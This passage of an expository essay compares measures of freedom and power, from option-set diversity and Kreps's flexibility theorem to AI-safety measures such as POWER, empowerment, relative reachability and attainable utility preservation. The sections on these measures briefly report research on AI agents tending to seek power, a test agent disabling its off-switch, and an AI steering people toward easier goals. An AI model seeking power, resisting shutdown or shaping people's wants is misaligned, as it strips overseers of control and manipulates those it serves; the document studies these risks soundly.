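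The drawback is that this method can need many weights. Any group of options could in principle share an attribute, so 8 options allow 2⁸ − 1 = 255 attributes, compared with at most 56 dissimilarities (8 × 7, because the dissimilarity between two options may depend on the direction). Restricting the attributes to a sensible pattern reduces the number. If each attribute must cover an unbroken stretch of the timetable, as "leaves before ten" does but "leaves at an odd-numbered hour" doesn't, Ana's six departures allow 21 attributes instead of 63.

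Nehring and Puppe also argue for the formula itself. Suppose each policy could lead to various option sets with different probabilities, and an evaluator compares policies by expected value. If she always likes one policy at least as much as another when it makes every attribute at least as likely to be available, her values must fit the formula for some set of weights.

The argument does not fix the weights, so they can reflect more than how different the options are. With a large weight on "has enough to eat", a good life would rank above starvation even when each is the only option. Someone who thinks that quality affects the value of freedom but not its amount should therefore choose weights that rank all sets with only one option equally. The argument also does not settle who decides which differences count.

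### Effective numbers

Biologists often measure diversity by an effective number of types, which is lower than the actual number when some types are rare. If each type i makes up a share pᵢ of the population, the usual formula is (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)). At q = 0 this is the number of types. At q = 2 it is 1 divided by the probability that two random draws are of the same type. In this formula, any two types count as completely different.

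Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, extended them to types that are partly similar. Let Zᵢⱼ be the similarity of i and j, from 0 for unrelated types to 1 for identical ones. The effective number is then

(Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), where (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ.

With equal shares and q = 0, each option counts as 1 divided by its total similarity to all the options, including itself. Suppose Ana's departures are 0.9 similar to one another and her destinations are unrelated. Each departure has a total similarity of 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5. The six together count as 6/5.5, or about 1.09, so Ana has about 3.09 effective options, or 1.63 bits. As the similarity between departures falls from 1 to 0, the number of effective options rises smoothly from 3 to 8, so this measure is a continuous version of the group count.

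The result depends heavily on q. At q = 2, Ana has about 1.83 effective options, but she would have 3 if only one bus went to the city, so the five extra departures appear to reduce her choice. Nehring and Puppe complain that nobody has explained what q represents in the usual formula. For option sets, q = 0 seems the natural setting, because having many buses to the city does not make the sea a rarer option in any sense that affects Ana's freedom.

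Even at q = 0, adding an option can lower the effective number of options. Suppose buses an hour apart are 0.6 similar and buses two hours apart are 0.2 similar. The 8:00 and the 10:00 together make about 1.67 effective options, but adding the 9:00 reduces this to 1.57. This happens because every option gets an equal share. If we instead choose the shares that maximize the effective number, the 9:00 can have a share of zero, so adding it never lowers Ana's number.

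Duplicates might do harm in one sense, by making other options easier to overlook. Nehring and Puppe suggest measuring the expected diversity of a random sample, which could represent what a person with limited attention notices. Suppose Ana glances at three random entries in the timetable, possibly the same one more than once. With the attribute weights above, the expected value of what she sees is about 2.11 if there is one bus to the city and about 1.74 if there are six. The extra buses make her more likely to overlook the sea, although she can still go there.

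## Weighting options by what the person might come to want

Differences between options matter partly because people don't know in advance which differences they will care about. Ana can ignore the difference between the 8:00 and the 9:00 bus until she has an appointment at nine. So perhaps the weights should come from the preferences she might come to have.

The standard method in economics is simpler and values a set of options by its best member, a rule called indirect utility. If Ana likes the sea best, {sea} is as good as {city, sea, hills}, and the town could cancel every other trip without making her worse off. Under this rule, having a choice has no value in itself. Adding options makes a set better only if she prefers one of them to everything already in it.

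Potoms and Lauwers (2012), in *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences*, give some value to choice. Their rule compares the best options in each set and, if these are equally good, favours the set with more of them. They show that indirect utility and their rule share four axioms and differ only on whether two equally good options are better than one. Under their rule, being beheaded at dawn, an example they take from Sen, adds nothing to a set of twelve good options. But choice adds value only when options tie for best, so if Ana comes to like the sea even slightly more than the hills, the hills no longer count.

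### Kreps's theorem

The economist David Kreps kept the idea that only the best option matters but let the person be unsure which option that will be. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses an option set now and will choose one option from it later. His theorem assumes that there are finitely many options and that the person's ranking of sets satisfies three axioms:

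1. The ranking is complete and transitive.
2. A set is at least as good as any smaller set inside it.
3. If adding the options in B to A makes no difference, it still makes no difference after other options have joined A.

These axioms allow {city, sea} to be strictly better than both {city} and {sea}, which indirect utility rules out. But the third axiom excludes some rankings, including the one that counts groups of similar options, because an option can add a group to a large set but not to a smaller set inside it. Uncertainty about tastes therefore cannot justify counting groups.

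Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies the axioms exactly when some list of possible tastes s, with a score U(x, s) for each option x, represents it by

V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s), where the maximum is over the options x in A.

Each taste contributes the score of the best available option, and the sum runs over all the tastes the person might have.

We can construct suitable tastes from the ranking itself. A set is full if adding any option outside it would improve it. Any set becomes full once we add all the options that individually make no difference to it, and the third axiom ensures that adding them together makes no difference either. For each full set F, we define a taste that all the options outside F, and only those, satisfy. A set fails to satisfy this taste only if it lies wholly inside F, and by the second axiom such a set ranks no higher than F. If we give much larger weights to the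 tastes that come from lower-ranked full sets, a lower-ranked set always loses more weight from the tastes it fails to satisfy than a higher-ranked one does. We can then adjust the weights so that sets that tie in the ranking also have equal sums.

Since we can invent tastes this way, the theorem doesn't show that anyone has them in mind. The ranking also doesn't reveal how likely each taste is, because a taste with a chance of 0.5 and a score of 2 contributes as much as a certain taste with a score of 1. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, criticizes earlier versions of the theorem for this and lets the ranking depend on outside information. If a weather forecast changes how likely Ana is to want the sea but not how much she would enjoy it, her rankings under different forecasts help to separate likelihood from enjoyment. *Contingent preference for flexibility*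 (2013) gives a condition on such rankings under which the beliefs about tastes are unique.

A person whose tastes are certain can also have reason to want a larger set. Barberà and Grodal (2026), in *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice*, take the person's utility function as given and explain the desire for a larger set by uncertainty about a two-stage choice. Someone who will certainly want to go to the sea still has a reason to want a second way of getting there if the first might fail.

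### The link with diversity

Kreps's formula is submodular, so it discounts options that resemble what the person already has. For a single taste, let m(S) be the best score available in S. A new option x raises this score by U(x) − m(S), or by nothing if x is no better than what S already offers. If T contains all of S, then m(T) is at least m(S), so x can't add more to T than to S. Since this holds for each taste, it also holds for the sum over tastes.

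The attribute formula for diversity is the special case in which each taste depends on one attribute. Let the taste for attribute a give a score of λₐ to options that have it and 0 to all others. The best available score is then λₐ if at least one option in the set has the attribute, and 0 otherwise. Adding these best scores over all attributes gives the attribute formula.

The attribute formula is a special case of Kreps's formula, but the two describe the same measures as long as no score is negative. Suppose a taste gives the sea a score of 5, the lake 3 and the shop 0. We can replace it with a weight of 3 on the attribute "sea or lake" and a weight of 2 on "sea". The lake alone still scores 3, and the sea scores 5 with or without the lake. Any other taste can be split into weighted attributes in the same way.

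People who care about diversity and people who care about future preferences can therefore use the same formula while disagreeing about the weights. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* treats the sum either as expected indirect utility or as an additive measure of freedom over several attributes. If the weights represent future tastes, choice is still only a means to getting what one wants. If Ana becomes certain that she will want the sea, the formula reduces to indirect utility and her other options add no value.

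As with the square of the count, a ranking alone doesn't require the numbers to be submodular, because other numbers could represent the same order. The sizes of the numbers become meaningful when we compare policies with uncertain results. Nehring (1999) characterises expected indirect utility in this setting, using an axiom that favours more opportunities in expectation.

### What the residents are likely to want

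Suppose each resident has a 0.5 chance of wanting to go to the city, a 0.3 chance of wanting the sea and a 0.2 chance of wanting the hills. Getting the trip she wants is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, so V is the chance that she can get it.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The figures for Plan C assume that Ana and Ben never need the car at the same time. The five extra departures add nothing to Plan A, which is right if any bus to the city will do. The lake adds nothing to Plan B either, because there is no chance, on these figures, that anyone will want to go there.

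These values depend on Ana learning what she wants before she chooses. If she had to commit now, her best choice would be the city, with a 0.5 chance of being right. Keeping all three trips open until she knows raises that chance to 1. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), an exploratory hackathon paper, uses this distinction to explain why an AI system unsure of what people want should keep options open instead of pursuing an average of their possible goals.

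The paper illustrates the point with a puzzle in which a helper can push a box into a large room or a corridor. A human could then put the box in any of eight places in the room, compared with two or three in the corridor. But the human will want the box somewhere in the corridor, so maximising the number of options would be a mistake.

### Preferences a reasonable person might have

Weighting options by the chance that a person will want them gives little weight to those she is unlikely to want. If Ana has a 1% chance of wanting to attend a particular church, being able to attend it adds only 0.01 to her score. That may be an accurate forecast of her satisfaction, but it seems a poor measure of the freedom she would lose if the town closed the church.

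Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, began an approach that uses a set of eligible preferences and can work without probabilities. According to Puppe and Xu's *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, these might be the preferences of a person's different selves, of everyone in her society, or of any reasonable person. An option counts if it is the best one available according to at least one of these preferences. If a reasonable person could prefer the church, it counts even if Ana is very unlikely to go. Being beheaded at dawn doesn't count if no reasonable person would prefer it to the alternatives.

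Puppe and Xu call an option essential if removing it would reduce the freedom that the set gives. They require every set to have at least one essential option. They also require an option that is essential in a set to remain essential in any subset that contains it. To compare two sets, they pool the options from both, identify which are essential in the pool, and rank the set that contains more of these higher.

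The rule can rank sets of options in a cycle. Suppose everyone prefers an express train to the sea to any of three slow buses there, but people who love the sea disagree about which slow bus is best. Some people would rather go to the city and others to the hills. The three slow buses beat {city, hills} by 3 essential options to 2, and {city, hills} beats {express} by 2 to 1. But {express} beats the three slow buses by 1 to 0, because nobody would take a slow bus if the express were running.

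Puppe and Xu prove that their rule avoids such circles only if the essential options are always the top ones on a single ranking. The rule is then the same as Potoms and Lauwers's. It counts the options if they all tie and uses indirect utility if none do. Puppe and Xu reply that the single ranking need not be the person's own. If every strict ranking of the options were reasonable, every option would be essential and the rule would just count them. This preserves the interpretation but loses most of the information the different preferences were supposed to supply.

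Another way to avoid circles is to give each set a number. Potoms and Lauwers report a proposal by Pattanaik and Xu to count the options in a set that are best for some reasonable person. But then the three slow buses score 3, and adding the express reduces the score to 1. Kreps's formula avoids both circles and this drop, because it compares numbers and a new option can never lower the best available score. It also gives a red car little credit beside a blue one if even people who prefer red would lose little by taking the blue, whereas Pattanaik and Xu's count gives both cars full credit as long as some reasonable people prefer each colour.

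### Gravel's difficulty

Someone who values freedom for its own sake may find this approach too dependent on preferences. Puppe and Xu cite the economist Nicolas Gravel for the idea that if freedom has intrinsic value, every added option must improve a set, whatever anybody thinks of the option. *Ranking opportunity sets on the basis of their freedom of choice* (2005) describes the difficulty of combining freedom with the ability to satisfy preferences.

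A simple version of the conflict needs only two requirements: every added option makes a set strictly better, and two sets that satisfy every eligible preference equally well are equally good. Adding a slow bus to {express} makes the set better under the first requirement but only equally good under the second, because everyone would still take the express.

Giving each consideration some weight allows a ranking but doesn't remove the conflict. For example, a ranking that compares the best options first and uses the number of options to break ties would satisfy the first requirement, but it would also count adding the option of being beheaded at dawn as an improvement. It is more plausible to give up the first requirement and count an added option only if someone with an eligible preference would choose it. Options could then still matter when the person herself is unlikely to want them,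 although the ranking would depend heavily on which preferences are eligible.

### Power as average attainable value

What Ana does today affects what she can do tomorrow. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea of averaging over possible tastes to sequences of choices like these. It studies whether AI agents would tend to seek power, which it defines as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

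In their model, a reward function R gives a number to every state of the world. At each step an agent takes an action, which determines the chances of moving to each state. Rewards one step later count γ times as much, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Let V*(s, R) be the highest expected discounted total that the agent can obtain from state s, including the reward for being in s. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)].

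The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

This is Kreps's formula with reward functions as the tastes and whole courses of action as the options. We take the value of the best available course under each reward function, then average these values across reward functions. Suppose every state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. If it can also move to a second state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If it can visit the second state but must return after each visit, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

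Turner and colleagues argue that POWER captures control that empowerment can miss. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can determine the state at a chosen later time. Suppose Ana can spend midday in either of two places and the evening in either of two others. In one bus network, her midday choice determines her evening place, while in another she can choose any combination. She has 1 bit of empowerment at each time in both networks. But if the rewards at the four places are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, the best total she can get averages about 1.23 in the first network and 1.33 in the second.

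POWER also assumes the agent always finds the best course of action. Turner and colleagues point out that some course of action includes buying the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say a person has the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a version that uses the course the agent would actually adopt for each reward function. In their example, the agent doesn't know how to reach two of the five possible end states. With uniform rewards, its POWER is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws, instead of 5/6. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random gets 1/2.

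Another limitation of POWER is that the reward function stays fixed after the first step. An agent with fixed tastes would pick the best of three towns and stay there, so a permanent choice among the towns has the same POWER as being free to move between them for life (3/4 with uniform rewards). If Ana's tastes changed every day, being able to move would be worth much more than a permanent choice. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to repeated choices in which tastes can change from one period to the next, which seems closer to what people value about not being locked in.

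### Choosing the distribution

The ranking now depends on which tastes are possible and how likely each one is. In the town, if tastes concern only destinations, Plan B is at least as good as Plan A whatever the probabilities, because Ana and Ben can both go everywhere under B that they can under A. This doesn't hold if departure times matter. Suppose the 0.5 chance of wanting the city divides equally among the six departure times, a person who wants one time won't accept another, and Plans B and C each have one bus to the city. Plan A still scores 1.0, but Plan C falls from 2.0 to about 1.17 and Plan B falls from 1.8 to about 0.97, which puts it last.

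Assuming independent uniform rewards also settles this question, though the assumption may look neutral. It treats the 8:00 and the 9:00 as no more alike than the city and the sea. The best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so Ana's eight options under Plan A would be worth 8/9 if each had its own draw, but 3/4 if the six departures shared one. Separate draws therefore rank sets of sure options exactly as the counting rule does. To recover the discount for duplicates, we need tastes under which similar options tend to be good or bad together.

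Turner and colleagues accept that POWER depends on the distribution of rewards, and that a distribution rewarding only a particular dead end gives that dead end the highest POWER. They therefore consider every way of reassigning the rewards among the states. Suppose one bus stop serves only the city and another serves the sea and the hills. If the chances of wanting the city, the sea and the hills are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the city stop is better, by 0.6 to 0.4. But these chances can be assigned to the three places in six ways, and the stop with two destinations is better in four of them.

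Their theorem generalises this. If the options at one state include a copy of the options at a second, at least as many reassignments favour the first state as favour the second. The proof pairs each reassignment that favours the second state with one that favours the first, obtained by swapping the corresponding states.

This is good evidence that having more options tends to help an agent whose goals we know nothing about, but much weaker evidence that it tends to help a person. We know that Ana is more likely to want food than hunger, so a reassignment that reverses this shouldn't get equal weight. Turner and colleagues note that some reassignments may be more likely than others.

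Even with better information about people, the town's averages can hide individuals. Ben's score of 0.8 under Plan B is little help to him if he is certain to want the hills. The hackathon paper suggests using a wide, nearly uniform spread of goals to be safe, perhaps submitted by the people concerned, though it notes that they might misreport their goals to gain influence. A wide spread protects unusual wants, but it also gives some weight to options that hardly anyone would use. It seems wiser to try several defensible distributions and trust a ranking only as far as the distributions agree on it.

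### When the options shape the tastes

So far the chances have been the same under every plan. But Ben may lose interest in travelling if he can only ever walk to the shop. If the shop is all he wants after some years of Plan A, his score rises from 0 to 1, and Plan A's total rises from 1.0 to 2.0. That equals Plan C's original total, although Ben has gained no options.

The town can avoid this mistake by judging all the plans by the same tastes, but it still has to choose between Ben's original tastes and his adapted ones. All three plans score 2.0 by his adapted tastes, since each lets him go to the shop, while Plan C is best by his original tastes. Plan C is at least as good as the others either way, so here the town can choose it without deciding which tastes to use. In other cases, each plan might lead people to prefer it, and then comparing the plans by both sets of tastes would give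 no answer.

In *Measuring Opportunity*, Sugden proposes measuring a person's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general instead of the preferences he happens to have, because people often lack stable or consistent preferences. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he adds that a person regards the preferences he will act on in future as his own, even if he doesn't yet know what they will be. This gives Ben a reason to care now about trips he may want later, but it doesn't settle whether a future in which he wants little and gets it is better than one in which he wants more and gets most of it.

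A fixed list of tastes may also leave out wants that nobody has foreseen. Sugden (2010) argues in *Opportunity as mutual advantage* that measures based on the contents of option sets miss open-ended aspects of opportunity that liberals should value. A bus to the hills might lead Ana to take up climbing, which wasn't on anyone's list when the town chose its plan. Leaving some weight for unknown tastes would help, but someone would have to guess which options those tastes would favour.

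The problem is worse if whoever provides the options can also influence the person's tastes. The hackathon paper warns that an AI system maximising the average over possible goals could steer people towards goals that are easier to satisfy. It suggests limiting how fast the distribution of goals may change, for instance to some number of bits per year. This limit would slow the steering but not stop it, and would also delay the system's response when people change their minds for good reasons.

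## Weighting futures by how reliably and how soon they can be reached

On almost all the trips so far, Ana has been certain to reach the place she picks. But her reachable futures also include trips in a car that seldom starts or on a bus line that opens in ten years. Counting these trips in full overstates what she can do, and leaving them out understates it. Most proposals for giving them partial weight come from AI research, where a program has to plan even though its actions don't always have the intended effect.

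### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. They treated a person's actions as the input to a noisy telephone line and the later state of the world as its output. Empowerment is the capacity of that line, the largest amount of information that the actions can carry to the later state:

E = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)], over all ways of choosing the action A at random.

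H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the later state S′ for someone who hasn't seen Ana's action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they have.

If each of Ana's k actions is certain to lead to a different place, the second term is zero. The first is largest when she picks each action equally often, so her empowerment is log₂ k bits. Two buses to exactly the same state count as one option. If all her actions lead to the same lottery, an observer who sees her action learns nothing about where she will end up, and her empowerment is 0 bits.

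Now suppose there is some noise. Ana can ask a driver for the sea or the city, but one time in ten he mishears and takes her to the other. If she asks for each equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about where she ends up. Knowing her request reduces this to 0.47 bits, so her empowerment is 0.53 bits. If instead the driver hears perfectly but one bus in ten fails to turn up, leaving her at home, her empowerment is 0.9 bits. Her chance of getting the trip she wants is 90% in both cases, but empowerment is higher in the second because finding her at the sea leaves no doubt that she asked for it.

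The random choice of actions in the formula is used only to find the capacity. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that it doesn't describe how the person acts, because the capacity measures the influence she could have.

A more serious problem is that the formula contains no goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways an assistant could set up a person's surroundings for three steps. In one, she can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. In the other, she can attain one of four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is higher with the switches, even though they have no bearing on her goals and with them she can't attain any of the four.

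Even a perfect channel can be useless. Suppose the driver always takes Ana to the place she didn't ask for, and she never catches on. Her empowerment is still the full 1 bit, because her request determines where she ends up, but she never gets the trip she wants.

### Reachability and attainable utility

Other researchers looked at the loss of particular futures. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to stop an AI agent from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. They define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs if it takes the best course and γ is at most 1. A state it can never reach gets 0. The penalty compares the current state x with a baseline b, for instance the state that would have resulted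 if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0), summed over all states y.

Each of the |S| states has the same weight, and only losses of reachability count toward the penalty. In a world with ten states, an action that lowers the reachability of two states from 1 to 0, and of a third from 1 to 0.5, gets a penalty of 0.25 even if it makes five others reachable. Comparing empowerment before and after the action can miss such losses, because losing one state and gaining another can leave the number of bits unchanged.

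An older penalty measured only how hard it was to get back to the baseline, so it was the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues compared it with relative reachability in a small grid world where the agent had to push a box aside. With the older penalty, the agent pushed the box into a corner where it got stuck, whichever baseline they used. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route that left the box movable. They acknowledge that people value some states much more than others and suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback.

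Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a list of reward functions. To penalize an action, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, add up how much it changes the agent's ability to earn each reward, compared with doing nothing, and divide by the agent's total ability to earn them. The reward functions have equal weight, though one with larger values affects the result more. Gains count as well as losses. If only losses counted, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without a penalty, since this only increases what it can earn later.

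In their tests, an agent with this penalty got the best outcome in all five grid worlds, while a version that counted only losses disabled its off-switch. The rewards were random, and as few as five could be enough to prevent a side effect. This suggests that the ability to pursue one goal often comes with the ability to pursue others, at least in worlds this small. Krakovna and colleagues caution that penalising gains can also hinder changes that people would welcome.

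Both penalties concern what the AI agent can do, which may be very different from what people can do. Both are also proportional to probability. If Ana can choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two different destinations, each of the four destinations has a reachability of one half. The total is 2, the same as if she could be sure of reaching either of two destinations.

### The chance of attaining a goal

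Heitzig and Potham measure the person's own abilities. For each possible goal, they suppose that Ana is pursuing it and calculate her goal-attainment capability, C. C is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if events have ended without it. Otherwise, it is γ times the expected value of C one step later, with γ between 0 and 1. C is therefore the probability that she attains the goal, with success after n steps discounted by γⁿ.

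Suppose the car starts one morning in five and γ is 0.9 per morning. If Ana has only one morning to try, her capability C for reaching the sea is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If she can keep trying, C = 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.8 × C, which gives C ≈ 0.64. Krakovna and colleagues' reachability would also be 0.64, but it assumes that the traveller always makes the best choice, whereas C depends on a model of how Ana would really behave. If she has a one-in-two chance of oversleeping each morning, C falls to 0.47.

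Speed and reliability can conflict. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person tells a robot which of two things to do, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot can act at once or ask her to confirm, starting again if her answers differ. With γ = 0.99, her capability for either goal is 0.891 if the robot acts at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The second confirmation lowers her capability because the added delay outweighs the reduction in mistakes.

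Heitzig and Potham's six axioms for C allow forms other than a discounted probability, such as a rule that averages the squares of the later capabilities and then takes the square root. They say they chose the simplest form for pragmatic reasons. This choice partly determines, before they combine the goals, how much a 50% chance of reaching one counts.

### From seven axioms to a formula

To combine the capabilities into a figure for individual power, I, they propose seven axioms:

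- **I1, neutrality.** Power depends on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are.
- **I2, continuity and monotonicity.** Power changes continuously with each capability and rises when any of them rises.
- **I3, independence.** If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, how attainable it is doesn't affect which situation gives more power.
- **I4, unreachable goals.** Adding a goal with a capability of 0 changes nothing.
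- **I5, reliability preference.** Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- **I6, delay invariance.** Multiplying all capabilities by the same discount doesn't change which of two situations gives more power.
- **I7, composition additivity.** If two situations don't affect each other and each joint goal combines one goal from each, power over both together is the sum of the separate powers.

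By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, a ranking that satisfies I1 to I4 must come from adding up some increasing function f of each capability. The function f is the same for every goal, and f(0) = 0.

I6 makes f a power function, f(C) = C^ζ, apart from a constant factor. With other functions, a delay can change which set of goals ranks higher. If f(C) = C + C², for example, one goal with a capability of 1 scores 2, and two goals at 0.6 each score 1.92 together. If a delay halves all the capabilities, the single goal scores 0.75 and the pair 0.78, so the pair now ranks higher. With a power function, the delay multiplies every term by the same number, so the order can't change. Logarithms and negative powers would also keep the order, but they are undefined for a goal that the person can't attain.

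I5 then requires ζ to be greater than 1. Suppose two goals have capabilities of 0.5 each, and a change makes them 0.7 and 0.3. With ζ = 2, the sum of the squares rises from 0.50 to 0.58, as I5 requires. With ζ = 1 the sum stays the same, and with a smaller ζ it falls.

The logarithm comes from I7. Heitzig and Potham take the capability for a joint goal to be the product of the two separate capabilities. Adding up C^ζ over all the joint goals then gives the product of the two separate sums, and only a logarithm turns every such product into a sum. With bits as the unit, the result is

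I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over the person's possible goals.

In the earlier version of this work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) gave a weaker justification for the logarithm. They called the choice "somewhat arbitrary" because aggregating across people involves another transformation anyway.

I3 applies to goals the same independence condition that caused the problem with the red car. If reaching the city by nine and reaching it by ten are separate goals, each counts in full, so the sum depends heavily on how finely the list divides goals. Duplicate actions don't change the sum, at least when Ana makes a single choice without mistakes, because her capability for a goal is then the best that any of her actions offers. In that case, the sum is Kreps's formula with goals in place of tastes.

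I5 is the most doubtful axiom. Suppose Ana has a 0.4 chance of getting to the clinic when she needs to and a 0.6 chance of getting to the cinema. By I5, moving 0.1 of probability from the clinic to the cinema increases her power. Most people would object that the clinic matters more, but I1 rules this out as a reason. I5 seems much more plausible when the goals are of similar importance.

### How much a half chance should count

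At ζ = 2, a half chance counts as a quarter of a certainty, so four half chances match one certainty. At ζ = 3 it takes eight, and at ζ just above 1 it takes slightly more than two. The next table omits discounting and treats each destination as a goal.

| Ana's situation | Sum of C² | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses between two sure places | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| She chooses between two coin tosses, with four possible places in all | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
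| She goes to one place whatever she does | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One coin toss sends her to either of two places whatever she does | 0.5 | −1 bit | 0 bits |

Raising the exponent ζ reduces the weight of distant goals as well as unreliable ones. With γ = 0.9, a trip that takes seven steps and is sure to succeed has a capability of 0.48. Squaring reduces this to 0.23, slightly less than the 0.25 for an immediate half chance. Someone who raises ζ only because she cares more about reliability would also have to raise γ to keep distant goals from losing weight.

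Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 from symmetry. When a person can bring about any of k outcomes for sure, her power is log₂ k bits, and they regard her as all-powerful and nature as powerless. If each outcome instead has a chance of 1/k whatever she does, the roles are reversed, so her power should be −log₂ k bits. The formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k for this case, which matches only if ζ = 2.

The idea also works when the outcome depends on both the person's choice and chance. Suppose Ana picks one of m lotteries, each lottery has n equally likely outcomes, and no two lotteries share an outcome. At ζ = 2 her power is log₂ m − log₂ n, which is the number of bits her choice determines minus the number chance determines. The choice between two coin tosses gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, as in the table.

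The symmetry does not hold when the chances are uneven. With the driver who mishears one request in ten, Ana has 0.53 bits of influence and there are 0.47 bits of noise, a difference of 0.06 bits. But her capability for each place is 0.9, so her power at ζ = 2 is log₂(2 × 0.9²), or about 0.70 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that influence minus noise can't exceed individual power at ζ = 2 for a person who makes no mistakes, and here the difference is far below that limit.

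The argument is also hard to reconcile with their requirement that every state satisfy at least one goal, which stops power from falling below zero. Suppose "be at home" is one of Ana's possible goals and she starts at home. She has already attained that goal, so it adds 1 to every sum in the table. She then gets 0.58 bits from the coin toss she can't influence and 1 bit from the trip she can't avoid, even though neither involves any choice.

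Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement and exclude goals that already hold at the start, so power can be negative. They also allow attempts that end without satisfying any goal. But then if Ana can choose between the sea and the city and a bus turns up half the time, her power is −1 bit, the same as for a coin toss she can't influence. Her empowerment would be 0.5 bits with the bus and 0 with the coin toss.

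Heitzig and Potham also favor ζ = 2 because it gives a simple formula for influence minus noise and resembles a known type of entropy. These are reasons of mathematical convenience, with little bearing on whether a 50% chance is worth a quarter as much as a certainty. Someone who thinks that a lottery and a fixed fate leave a person equally powerless would set ζ to 1, but I5 excludes that value. It therefore seems best to treat 2 as a convention and check whether a conclusion also holds at 1.5 and 3.

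Setting ζ to 1 would not make individual power the same as empowerment either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the two measures in 50,000 random one-step situations with eight actions and five outcomes, treating every outcome as a goal and assuming that the person made no mistakes. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, so the measures put about four in five pairs of situations in the same order. These assumptions favoured agreement, because they ruled out useless switches and driving to the wrong place.

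### When more options mean less power

People also fail to attain goals because they make mistakes, and a long list of options gives them more ways to do so. Heitzig and Potham model this with a Boltzmann chooser, who is e^β times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular one of the others. With k options, each leading for certain to a different goal, her chance of picking the right one is e^β/(e^β + k − 1). Without discounting, her power is

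I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ [e^β/(e^β + k − 1)].

Another option increases the first term and lowers the second. Treating k as continuous, the two effects balance when 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), which gives

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best number of options is about 19.

| Number of options | Chance of picking the right one | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.86 bits |
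| 8 | 0.74 | 2.14 bits |
| 19 | 0.53 | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.51 bits |
| 364 | 0.05 | 0 bits |

So 364 options are worth no more to her than one. Her empowerment with 364 options would still be 8.5 bits, because channel capacity doesn't account for mistakes. Kreps's formula can't produce this result either.

Long lists can plausibly overwhelm people, but the figure of 19 is a poor guide for designing menus. At the size that maximises her power, the person picks the wrong option almost half the time. With ζ = 2, her chance of success at the best size is close to one half whenever β is fairly large, not just when β = 3. At ζ = 3, the best menu has only 9 or 10 options, and she succeeds about 70% of the time.

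The result also depends on the type of mistake. In some of their examples, Heitzig and Potham instead assume that the person picks at random with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses correctly. If she picks at random 10% of the time, her chance of success never falls below 0.9, however long the menu is. Her power then keeps rising with every added option, so there is no best menu size. A real timetable is probably somewhere in between, since a longer one is harder to read but still easy to search if it is sorted by destination. Both models also treat catching the 9:00 bus instead of the 8:00 as a complete failure if the two are separate goals.

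### Choices that affect each other

Bits add across independent choices, as with Ana's weekends, but I7 assumes both that the choices have independent surroundings and that she makes them separately. If Ana is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 3, two separate menus of 4 options give her 1.60 bits each at ζ = 2, or 3.20 in total. A single list of the 16 combinations gives her only 2.39, because she makes more mistakes when choosing from it.

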